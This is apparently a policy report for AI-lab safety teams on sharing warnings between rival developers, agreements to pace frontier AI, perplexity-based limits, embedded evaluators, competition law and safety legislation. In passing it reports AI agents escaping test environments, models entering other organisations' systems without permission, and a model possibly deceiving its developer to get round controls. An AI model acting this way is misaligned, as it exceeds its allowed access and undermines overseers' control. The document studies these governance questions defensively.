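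Access to a rival's model can also serve commercial purposes. According to iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access shortly after the tests, alleging that OpenAI had broken the terms of service by using Claude data to compete. Nicholas Carlini, who worked on Anthropic's half of the tests, still hoped that joint testing would become a "regular practice". Bowman and colleagues expected it to remain a small part of their work, because it takes a lot of organising and each side knows the other's models less well than its own. They thought publishing the tests would reach more developers.

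The two companies tried again early in 2026, when they and their lawyers worked on a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercially available models and not to keep each other's data. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described the talks as still under way in September. The South Korean broadcaster SBS, in *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, cited a source who said it was unclear whether the companies had completed the deal before the July attack. Both companies declined to comment. Even if completed, the deal would not have covered the unreleased model that was mainly responsible for that attack.

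### Musk's proposal for review before release

In July 2026 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, suggested that the leading companies hold a call every few weeks about safety and security, and that each give its competitors a week or two to examine a new model before release. Il Foglio (2026) reports that he meant this review for models much more advanced than their predecessors. Under his proposal, the government would step in only if a company ignored a problem that someone had raised. Musk argued that officials without deep technical knowledge can't easily judge whether a model is ready, whereas "competitors can keep each other honest" (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*).

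Testing one another's unreleased models would go well beyond existing practice, since members of the Frontier Model Forum don't share them with one another. Competitors have the skill to find faults and a strong motive to look for them. Suppose a company has missed a serious fault and each of four rivals has an independent 30% chance of finding it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%.

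The same motive could lead rivals to exaggerate. If each of the four has a 10% chance of raising a serious but mistaken objection, there is a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) that A will face at least one. Letting any reviewer stop a release would therefore cause many needless delays, but the reviews would achieve little if A could ignore every objection. One compromise is to require each objector to supply a test that A can run itself.

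Two weeks is also too short to fix some of the problems a review might reveal. Company A needed three months to repair its fault, so after the review it would have to postpone the release or release the model with the fault. A review just before release also can't prevent accidents during earlier testing, which is when OpenAI's agents escaped. The review would also show rivals exactly how capable the new model is, which can make a close race more dangerous. Rivals might even be able to copy some of the model's abilities by training on its answers.

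Musk wanted the scheme to begin "immediately", but he was still proposing it in September. Altman instead backed Amodei's plan for outside evaluators. A company that believes in review by rivals could invite them to test its next model without waiting for an agreement.

### Why a true warning can look like a trick

If one AI company's warning persuades a competitor to delay, the first company gains ground whether or not the danger is real, and the competitor knows this. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, examines this problem with two competing companies. Each has a private system for detecting danger, and each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. If the receiver suspects that the sender has exaggerated the risk, the two may not act together even when the evidence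 is good.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much suspicion matters. Before hearing from A, B thinks there is a 20% chance that their shared training method is dangerous. B expects A to send a warning 90% of the time if the danger is real, and 60% of the time if it isn't, because a false alarm might slow B down. A warning then raises B's estimate only to 27%. If B could run A's test on its own model, and the test detected a real danger 90% of the time and gave a false alarm 10% of the time, a positive result would raise B's estimate to 69%. A warning would also raise it to 69% if sending one were so harmful to A that it would send a false one only 10% of the time.

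| What B receives | B's estimate that the danger is real |
|---|---|
| A's word | 27% |
| A warning that is costly for A | 69% |
| A's word, and a bad result when B runs the test | 77% |
| A costly warning, and a bad result when B runs the test | 95% |

The second problem the ICML paper describes is a "hysteresis trap". Hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its past as well as on present conditions. In the model, companies fear losing their place in the race, so they set too high a risk threshold for acting, and even a compelling warning doesn't lead them to act together.

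A simpler example than the paper's shows how this can happen. Suppose a safety project would reduce B's payoff by 10 but prevent a loss of 100 if the danger is real. If A doesn't do the same, B also falls behind and loses another 20. B will then start the project alone only if it thinks the danger is more than 30% likely. If both companies are already doing the project, B will continue as long as it thinks the danger is more than 10% likely, provided that it would gain little by stopping and pulling ahead. At 20%, both companies would therefore continue a project they were already doing, but neither would start one alone. If both are racing, a warning that raises B's estimate from 5% to 25% should alarm B but won't make it start the project alone.

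A warning could even speed B up. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that a limited disaster won't slow a race unless it changes what companies gain or lose by racing, for instance by making them liable for harm. In its model, a company that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's responds to such a disaster by hurrying to finish first. A's team should therefore offer evidence about B's model wherever it can, since B can easily accept that A's model is dangerous and still believe that its own is fine.

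Both arguments are theoretical, and neither shows how often real companies distrust one another's warnings. But China Daily's response to American talk of a slowdown suggests that such suspicion exists.

### Making a warning believable

According to the ICML paper, a warning is most credible when the receiver can almost verify the evidence on its own. For company A, that means sending B a test that B can run on its own model, with the settings and scoring rules, instead of a summary of A's findings.

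A should send ordinary results along with the alarming ones. The paper finds that a company can destroy trust in everything it shares by selecting evidence to make a warning look more severe. Twenty frightening transcripts from 40 attempts show a much higher failure rate than twenty from 10,000. If A leaves out the total and B later discovers that the failure rate was 0.2%, B will discount A's next warning, which may be more serious.

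The sender can also make its warning more credible by accepting a disadvantage it would avoid if the warning were false. A could announce that its own model has the fault and postpone the release, as in the opening example. It could publish a result that favours a competitor, as Anthropic did with o3. B has more reason to distrust a warning about a danger found only in B's products, because A loses nothing by giving it.

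To avoid setting thresholds too high, safety staff at both companies can agree in advance on which test to use and what result would justify a repair. They are more likely to settle on a sensible threshold before either knows whose model will fail. The paper suggests a simplified way of scoring early warnings, based on a published argument that a particular AI system is safe from scheming. A shared method leaves less room for exaggeration. Comparing tests also raises fewer competition-law concerns than agreeing on release dates.

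A neutral third party could test both companies' models and tell each what it needs to know. Government institutes such as AISI and CAISI already test models from several developers. In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American stockbrokers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Other developers may not see a body founded by three competitors as neutral.

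Private evaluators could do the job too, but their contracts may prevent it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026 that the companies and evaluators were discussing a rule barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The rule would protect trade secrets, but it would also prevent an evaluator who saw a fault at one company from looking for it at another.

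### How failure shows

A warning does little good if it arrives after the rival has released its model. OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's models on 27 August 2025, about three weeks after OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which neither report tested. The companies had exchanged results privately before that, so each heard from the other earlier than the publication date suggests. A safety team should record when it found a fault, when someone at the rival received the warning, and when the rival released its next model. If most of the delay was in A's own approval process, the team can fix that without anyone else's help.

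Lawyers can also remove everything useful from a finding before approving it. Reuters reported that, as recently as 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with decided what to publish, though it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports, but said that it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose major redactions. A person who knew of past dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk. The team can check whether a redacted warning is still useful by asking a colleague who didn't work on it to reproduce the result from it.

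The most serious sign that warning-sharing has failed is the same fault appearing at another company. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments, and Anthropic reported four cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems (Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). All three belong to the Frontier Model Forum and had agreed more than a year earlier to share information about such dangers. Some of Anthropic's cases dated from April, but the company found them only when it reviewed its tests in July, so it could not have warned the others in the spring.

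*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a shared system that raises an alarm when the same kind of jailbreak works on models from two or more companies within a set period. The same rule could apply to escapes from test environments, if companies reported near-misses quickly enough. When a fault recurs, A's team should find out whether anyone had noticed it, whether a warning reached somebody at B who could act on it, and whether B ran the test. A better warning would not have helped if B saw the fault in the test and released the model anyway.

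## Agreeing with rivals to slow down

Company B may run company A's test, find a fault in its own model and release the model anyway, because a three-month repair would put it behind everyone else. A will be tempted to do the same if its lead is short. If both waited, neither would fall behind the other. To agree to wait, they must settle what each will stop doing, what starts and ends the restriction, who checks compliance, and what happens if one company breaks the agreement.

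OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers could collectively limit how fast frontier capability grows each year, backed by a new international organisation, but gave no figure for the limit. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies took up the idea of pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up.

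### What an agreement could limit

| Activity | How a breach might show | What a company could still do | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Records of computing power, if the company opens them | Improve finished models and work out methods for the next run | Anthropic moved the start of a training run from November to January |
| Public release | Anyone can see it | Use the model internally, even to build its successor | OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra |
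| Internal use | Logs, or staff who speak up | Train further models | OpenAI paused evaluation of its most capable models |
| Research done by AI | Logs of the tasks AI agents worked on | Give the same research to people or older models | Anthropic waits 14 days before a new frontier model helps to build later ones |

A limit on releases is the easiest to check, but it does nothing to prevent accidents inside a company. The model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, for example, had never been released. A limit on training applies earlier, but researchers can keep finding better methods while it lasts and then use them all at once when it ends.

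Amodei's main concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build the next generation of models. Letting a model do this with no human involvement would be "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company", he wrote, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He compares a waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic waits 14 days, with safety work exempt, and he wants Congress to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days.

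The comparison makes sense if we count how many generations of models could follow one another in a year, assuming that each new model helps build its successor and that no progress happens during the wait.

| Days of work per generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 73 | 19 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

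As long as each generation of models takes months to develop, a 14-day wait barely slows a company. If AI ever cuts development to a few days, the same wait would remove most of the speed-up, though the company could still develop 19 generations a year. A 60-day wait would allow at most about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four. Older models and human researchers would keep working during the wait, so the slowdown would be smaller than the table shows.

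### What starts and ends the restriction

A date is the simplest trigger because everyone can tell when it arrives. But a date has no connection with danger, so a slowdown based on one may delay harmless models and end before anyone has fixed a dangerous one. The alternative is a capability threshold. Amodei has called for "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve to match, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

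OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a threshold of this kind on 22 November. Developers would commit not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's methods of reading a model's written reasoning. He expects that AI-driven research could bring rapid fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027, and he doubts that safety work will speed up as much (The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*). He did not say exactly what the milestone would be, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it (International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*, 2026).

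The end of a restriction may be harder to define than its start. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on a post about the proposal, argued that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, even when it is. If he is right, the companies will either wait indefinitely or resume when they lose patience. Company A's repair was easier to judge because A had a test that its model first failed and then passed. Companies could start with limits that end when a model passes such a test, and leave the general question of when AI is controllable for later.

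### Perplexity as a yardstick

For the threshold, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes a score called perplexity, together with other measurements. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over a large body of text the model has not seen, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A lower score means better prediction. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 40% would have a log-perplexity of −ln 0.4, or about 0.92.

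The score measures pretraining, the first stage of building a model. OpenAI published its own figures, and The Free Press Journal reports most of them. The third column below converts the figures into the typical (geometric average) probability of the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Abilities that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
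| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later OpenAI model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Models still to come | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown, but Pachocki expects them to be transformative |

OpenAI's mathematicians found the difference between a score of 40% and one of 47% startling, though the step looks small. Pachocki takes this as a reason to watch the score, since no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. It also makes setting a limit harder, because no one can tell from the current score which abilities will appear just above it.

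Companies also can't compare raw scores. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token, according to Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. A limit based on raw scores would therefore stop Anthropic first. OpenAI staff quickly replied that adjusting for this isn't hard. Suppose OpenAI's model splits a 400-byte passage into 100 tokens and scores 0.8 per token, while Anthropic's splits it into 125 and scores 0.7. OpenAI's total is 80 and Anthropic's is 87.5, so OpenAI's model predicts the passage better despite its higher score per token. Dividing each total by 400 × ln 2 gives 0.29 and 0.32 bits per byte, which can be compared if both companies use the same text.

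Microsoft has shown that direct comparison is possible in a special case. It reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, using OpenAI's tokens and test text with permission. The score was close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said other companies would need new shared test data.

A more serious objection is that perplexity misses everything that happens after pretraining, including reinforcement learning. Mint's *Explained* notes that Pachocki lists this weakness himself. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-5.2 scored little better on OpenAI's own graph than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. A limit just below GPT-4's score would therefore have let OpenAI develop its first reasoning models almost unhindered.

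Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a limit would slow progress. The study fitted a line to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and its base model's perplexity. At a fixed perplexity, the index rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. At those rates, a gain of 15 points would take about 26 months under a limit instead of 14. Ivanov presents this as the most a limit could slow progress, because companies would put more effort into the later stages, and warns that closed models may behave differently. The plausible range for progress under a limit is 35% to 75% of the normal speed.

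Developers might also cheat by training a model to have high perplexity. A model trained never to produce the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary English is infinite, however capable it is. Subtler tricks might work too. Stein-Perlman would prefer to limit computing power, or to require a delay before companies deploy each model. But a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, notes that much of the recent acceleration appears to come from using computing power more efficiently, which a limit on computing power would not cover. An agreement would probably need several measures, chosen so that if a company games one, another would reveal it.

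### Why hidden progress makes an agreement fragile

Gan, citing the economists Fudenberg and Koh, noted that a slower pace is harder to sustain when companies can hide their capabilities. A calculation with invented numbers shows one reason. Suppose company B has promised company A not to train a certain model, but gains $400 million for every month it trains the model in secret. Once A finds out, the agreement collapses and B loses $200 million a month for a year, or $2.4 billion. B gains nothing overall if A finds out within six months, but comes out $1.2 billion ahead if A takes nine.

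These calculations make the agreement look more stable than it is, because they leave out the lead B gains by training in secret. If that lead is large enough to win the race, A can't punish B by racing again. A must therefore be able to detect cheating before B gets decisively ahead, and B will need less time to do so as AI speeds up research.

Hidden progress can also destroy an agreement that everybody keeps. Suppose developer A sees an unexpectedly good model from developer B. B may have cheated, had a new idea, or finished the model before the agreement began. If A has a 5% chance each month of wrongly concluding that B cheated, the chance that it does so at least once in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%.

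Outsiders can learn of events inside AI companies months late. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a security test in May 2026. Google disclosed this on 18 September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

Publishing capabilities would solve part of the problem, but the race models showed that it can also make a close race more dangerous. Pachocki accepted that OpenAI's scores would show competitors more clearly where the company stood, but he thought the need for shared safety measures was more important. An inspector who reports only whether each company kept its promise could avoid this dilemma.

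### Embedded evaluators as inspectors

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace. They would check whether a company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He compares them to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place among a bank's staff.

An evaluator with inside access can measure how fast a company is improving its AI. Anthropic let METR review internal data and interview staff, which provided evidence that published models alone could not. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers thought much of the acceleration came from AI's help.

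Evaluators still have incomplete access at Anthropic and OpenAI. The other companies that signed the White House Accord promised only independent assessment, which does not have to involve a permanent presence. Thezvi points out that even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect.

Checking an agreement to slow down might require less access than assessing a model's safety. The evaluator has to know when a training run started, how much computing power it used and what the new model worked on, but doesn't need the model's design. If B split a forbidden run into 20 jobs and an evaluator inspected a random tenth of all jobs, the chance of inspecting at least one of the 20 would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Sampling works only if the list of jobs is complete and the evaluator can recognise a forbidden one.

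A breach of Anthropic's 14-day rule could be hard to recognise. During the wait, a new model may do safety research, but not research to make later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides which research belongs in each category. Some work belongs in both. For example, better training in following instructions made language models safer and far more useful. An evaluator would need examples of permitted and forbidden tasks, set before the wait begins, and a rule for doubtful cases.

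### What happens on breach

It would be better for companies to respond to a breach in proportion to its size. If company B begins a training run two weeks early, the others could begin theirs two weeks early too and keep the rest of the agreement. The natural response is for everyone else to start racing again, but that is a harsh penalty for a small breach and might make companies reluctant to report one. An accidental breach that B reports itself could also carry a lighter penalty than one an evaluator discovers.

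So far, companies that broke their promises have mostly faced only some embarrassment, and the White House Accord is voluntary. A company's statements to its investors are more credible, because a false one can lead to a lawsuit. In its prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic said it had "recently" chosen to delay a training run by more than a month to protect its models' weights from theft. Tech Trenches is scornful of the delay but accepts that it happened, because of the legal risk of lying to investors. According to thezvi, Anthropic also said in the prospectus that Amodei's call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". A safety team could propose that its company include the terms of a pause in its filings, but it should expect the lawyers to resist.

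### The attempt of 2026

On 4 June, Anthropic made the year's first call for the major developers to slow down or temporarily pause, in its report *When AI Builds Itself*. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed for a stock market listing only days earlier. The timing could easily lead readers in China to take the warning for marketing, though it doesn't make the warning false.

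In July, employees of frontier companies followed with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that more than a thousand of them have signed. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to use those tools yet. The signatories include Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise the statement.

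The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* shows that the signatories disagreed about what to build. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to reacting in a panic. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government stepped in. Leo Gao of OpenAI wanted an actual slowdown and wrote that nobody was willing to stop alone.

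Amodei's essay of 12 September made the proposal more specific. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what others did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Current models are strong enough for this, and he thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger.

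Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*). Later that month he told the UN Security Council that nobody should train an AI system without a strong case that it will stay under human control. Musk was still promoting his own scheme for review by rivals. Stephanie Chan, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said in her comment on the July statement that Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, had publicly supported having the ability to slow down.

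The White House Accord followed on 29 September. It included the first of Amodei's steps, outside assessment, but not the limit on pace.

On 30 November the two leading companies published new proposals within hours of each other. Amodei set out principles for legislation, including the compulsory wait before a new model helps build the next. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and requiring developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if people couldn't understand it (The Business Times' *Beyond our control*).

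Amodei's wait would restrict what a company may do with a new model, however capable it is, while OpenAI's limit would restrict capability itself. OpenAI's limit could in principle last for decades, since it would rise only as safety measures and people's own abilities improved. Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)). One missing detail is how to compare a model's abilities with people's, since a perplexity score doesn't show where human ability lies. The two companies could adopt both limits, but neither essay committed its author to the other's proposal.

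### Who held back and who carried on

Anthropic will extend its six-week training delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by January. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei had said in October that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

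In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost", and stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. Brockman said the company also suspended a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security (Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*). OpenAI complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals apply comparable standards.

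Both companies carried on with other work. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. OpenAI's perplexity graph includes an internal model well ahead of GPT-6.2.

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, a site hostile to Amodei's plan. Logan Kilpatrick, a manager at Google, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Meta and xAI signed the accord, but it doesn't oblige them to slow down. No Chinese company signed it, and Z.ai had a stronger open-weight model, GLM-5.3, available for testing by October.

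These releases and Anthropic's are weak evidence about pace, because the companies had probably trained most of the models before anyone made any commitments. If pacing has any effect, it should show in models released in 2027 and in what evaluators learn about training before then.

Each company that paused made its own decision, and none made its pause depend on a rival doing the same, so we can't say that the 2026 proposals produced a joint slowdown. The public commitments may still have made it easier for companies to pause. Anthropic's share price rose by almost 16% on the day it announced its delay, so at least investors didn't punish it. But the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the announcement may have had little to do with the rise.

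### Competition law

Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The main obstacle in the United States is the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, including plain agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal regardless of any justification. They judge most others by weighing harm to competition against benefits.

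An agreement to share threat data usually doesn't limit output. If company A tells company B about a jailbreak, both can still sell as much as they like, and their customers are safer. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to break the law. An agreement between A and B not to release a model until March looks much more like a limit on output, because two competitors have decided together to make customers wait for a better product.

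If sued under antitrust law, companies that agreed to a delay would argue that it makes everyone safer. That defense might fail, because the Supreme Court rejected a similar one in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, claiming that cheap work would endanger the public. The court held that competitors can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous, since that is a question for Congress. A shared safety test is more likely to survive a challenge, because it restricts only models that fail it. Companies would still risk a lawsuit if they set the standard where it happens to stop a newcomer. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, even if the government doesn't object to the agreement.

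There are reasons besides the law to be suspicious of an agreement between rivals to slow down. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's legislative plan would let incumbents write rules suited to companies with many lawyers and shut out newcomers. His objection applies even more to a private agreement, which no legislature has examined, but its strength depends on the terms. A limit on only the most capable models holds back the leaders and gives smaller companies time to catch up, whereas an expensive licence for every developer would protect the leaders.

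Congress could exempt pacing agreements from competition law, though other countries' authorities wouldn't be bound by the exemption. Companies have several options without one:

| Option | What it allows | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone | Any delay, with published reasons | Rivals may not follow |
| Joint safety research | Shared tests and repairs; companies that notify the government can limit damages to actual losses | Doesn't cover a joint delay |
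| An open standards body | Common tests and measures, with a say for small developers and outsiders | Takes time, and members may ignore the standard |
| A Justice Department review letter | A statement of whether the department currently intends to sue | Doesn't bind courts or private plaintiffs |
| A joint request for legislation | Companies may lobby together for a compulsory limit | Legislators may refuse |

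Even the first option carries some legal risk. In 2006 the FTC accused Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, of using a conference call with investors to invite its only rival to stop a price war. An AI company that says "we will wait if you do" could face a similar accusation. Anthropic's six-week delay is probably safer legally because it didn't depend on anyone's answer.

A safety team can do much of the preparation without discussing dates with a rival. It can measure its models' perplexity in bits per byte on text that others can use, and ask an evaluator whether the company's records would prove that a pause took place. If they wouldn't, the company can't yet show others that it has kept an agreement. The team should also write down what it would do with the extra time, because two companies gain nothing from waiting three months if they then release models with the same fault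 still in them.

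## Turning company practice into law

Company B must follow the law in any country where it does business, even if it turns down every agreement that company A proposes. Laws take a long time to pass and are hard to correct, so legislators often let an industry regulate itself first. The American chemical and nuclear industries both tried self-regulation after a disaster, with very different results.

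### Self-regulation in chemicals and nuclear power

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies feared strict new laws, and by the end of the decade their trade association required every member to join Responsible Care, a set of codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety. In its early years, the programme had no compulsory outside inspections and no real penalty for companies that ignored the codes.

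Andrew King and Michael Lenox measured the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used government records of toxic releases from several thousand factories between 1987 and 1996, weighted by how poisonous each chemical was, to compare each factory's emissions with what was normal for its size and industry. Members tended to be dirtier than their peers, and they improved more slowly than non-members after the programme began. Membership may have improved poor performers' reputations without making them change.

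Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later found that Responsible Care raised toxic air pollution at members' plants by about 16%, compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in a companion study, they found that it cut accidents by about 70%. A likely explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If AI companies behave similarly, voluntary standards will work better against failures that hurt the developer than against failures that hurt others.

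The nuclear operators did more. In 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams, which include staff borrowed from other plants, inspect and grade every American nuclear plant. The chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. Government rules also became stricter in those years, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the institute.

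Joseph Rees, who interviewed people throughout the industry for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), concluded that this peer pressure depended on the government regulator. The institute had criticised the management of one plant, Peach Bottom, for years without much effect. In 1987 the regulator shut the plant down after finding operators asleep on duty. The institute then took its criticism to the owner's board, and the top executives left.

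The Frontier Model Forum has no inspectors, and the five companies with the lowest grades in the AI Safety Index don't belong to it. The Forum will resemble the early chemical programme more than the nuclear institute until a regulator can stop a careless developer's work.

### How safety frameworks became law

A safety practice usually becomes law in stages. One company adopts it and publishes a description of it, other companies copy it, and a legislator can then argue that the practice is feasible because several companies already follow it.

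Publishing a safety framework was a company practice before it became a legal requirement. Anthropic published its framework in 2023, and 16 companies promised their own in Seoul the next year. In 2025 California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Its findings describe such frameworks as an industry best practice that the major developers had already adopted voluntarily, though not all of them reported enough. New York's governor then had her state's RAISE Act rewritten to follow California's wording closely. The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for developers to write a framework that matches safeguards to levels of risk.

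In June 2025, while arguing against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, Amodei gave a reason for making such practices compulsory. He wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already disclosed how they tested their models, but might have less incentive to do so as the models became more powerful (CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*).

Laws based on company practice may require only what most companies already do. California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to undergo outside audits, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 lets a company write its own framework and requires the company to follow it. The company can change the framework if it publishes its reasons, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to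 pause. xAI had a framework while SB 53 was in force, and the Index's reviewers still gave it a D.

### What a safety team supplies

Legislators can't write a workable rule without technical detail, and a safety team can provide much of it. Company A's team could supply the test that exposed the fault in its model, the failure rate at which it decided to repair the model, and the time and money the repair took. The team could also testify, with permission from policy staff and lawyers.

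Incident evidence is especially useful for checking definitions. Anthropic (2026), in its *Advanced AI Framework*, proposed that developers report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the government within 15 days. California's law uses a similar list. The July attack on Hugging Face shows how much such a list can miss:

| Reportable event in Anthropic's proposal | Did it happen in July? |
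|---|---|
| Someone steals a model's weights or maliciously alters them | No |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No, the damage was far too small |
| Loss of control of a model kills or injures someone | No |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The hacking test wasn't designed to provoke deception, but whether the agents deceived anyone is debatable, so the year's best-known AI accident might not have been reportable. A safety team that had compared the definition with its own incident log could have suggested adding a fifth kind of incident, in which a model enters another organisation's systems without permission.

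Companies have often lobbied against what their own safety staff wanted. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, while more than 100 current and former employees of frontier companies asked Governor Newsom to sign it. Anthropic asked for amendments that removed most of the state's power to act before harm occurred, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025, Greg Brockman of OpenAI helped fund a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act. In November 2026, Brockman signed OpenAI's proposal to limit AI capability.

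A company can also support a bill in its own name while a trade association it pays opposes the bill. A safety team should therefore ask the company's policy staff what the company's trade associations have told legislators. If the team's evidence was left out, the team should find out who decided to omit it.

### The laws so far

These laws set their computing thresholds by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations means a one followed by 26 zeros.

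| Law | Whom it covers | What it requires | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | A published safety framework, a report with each new model, and notice of serious incidents within 15 days | The state's emergency services office receives reports and the attorney general can sue; no compulsory audit |
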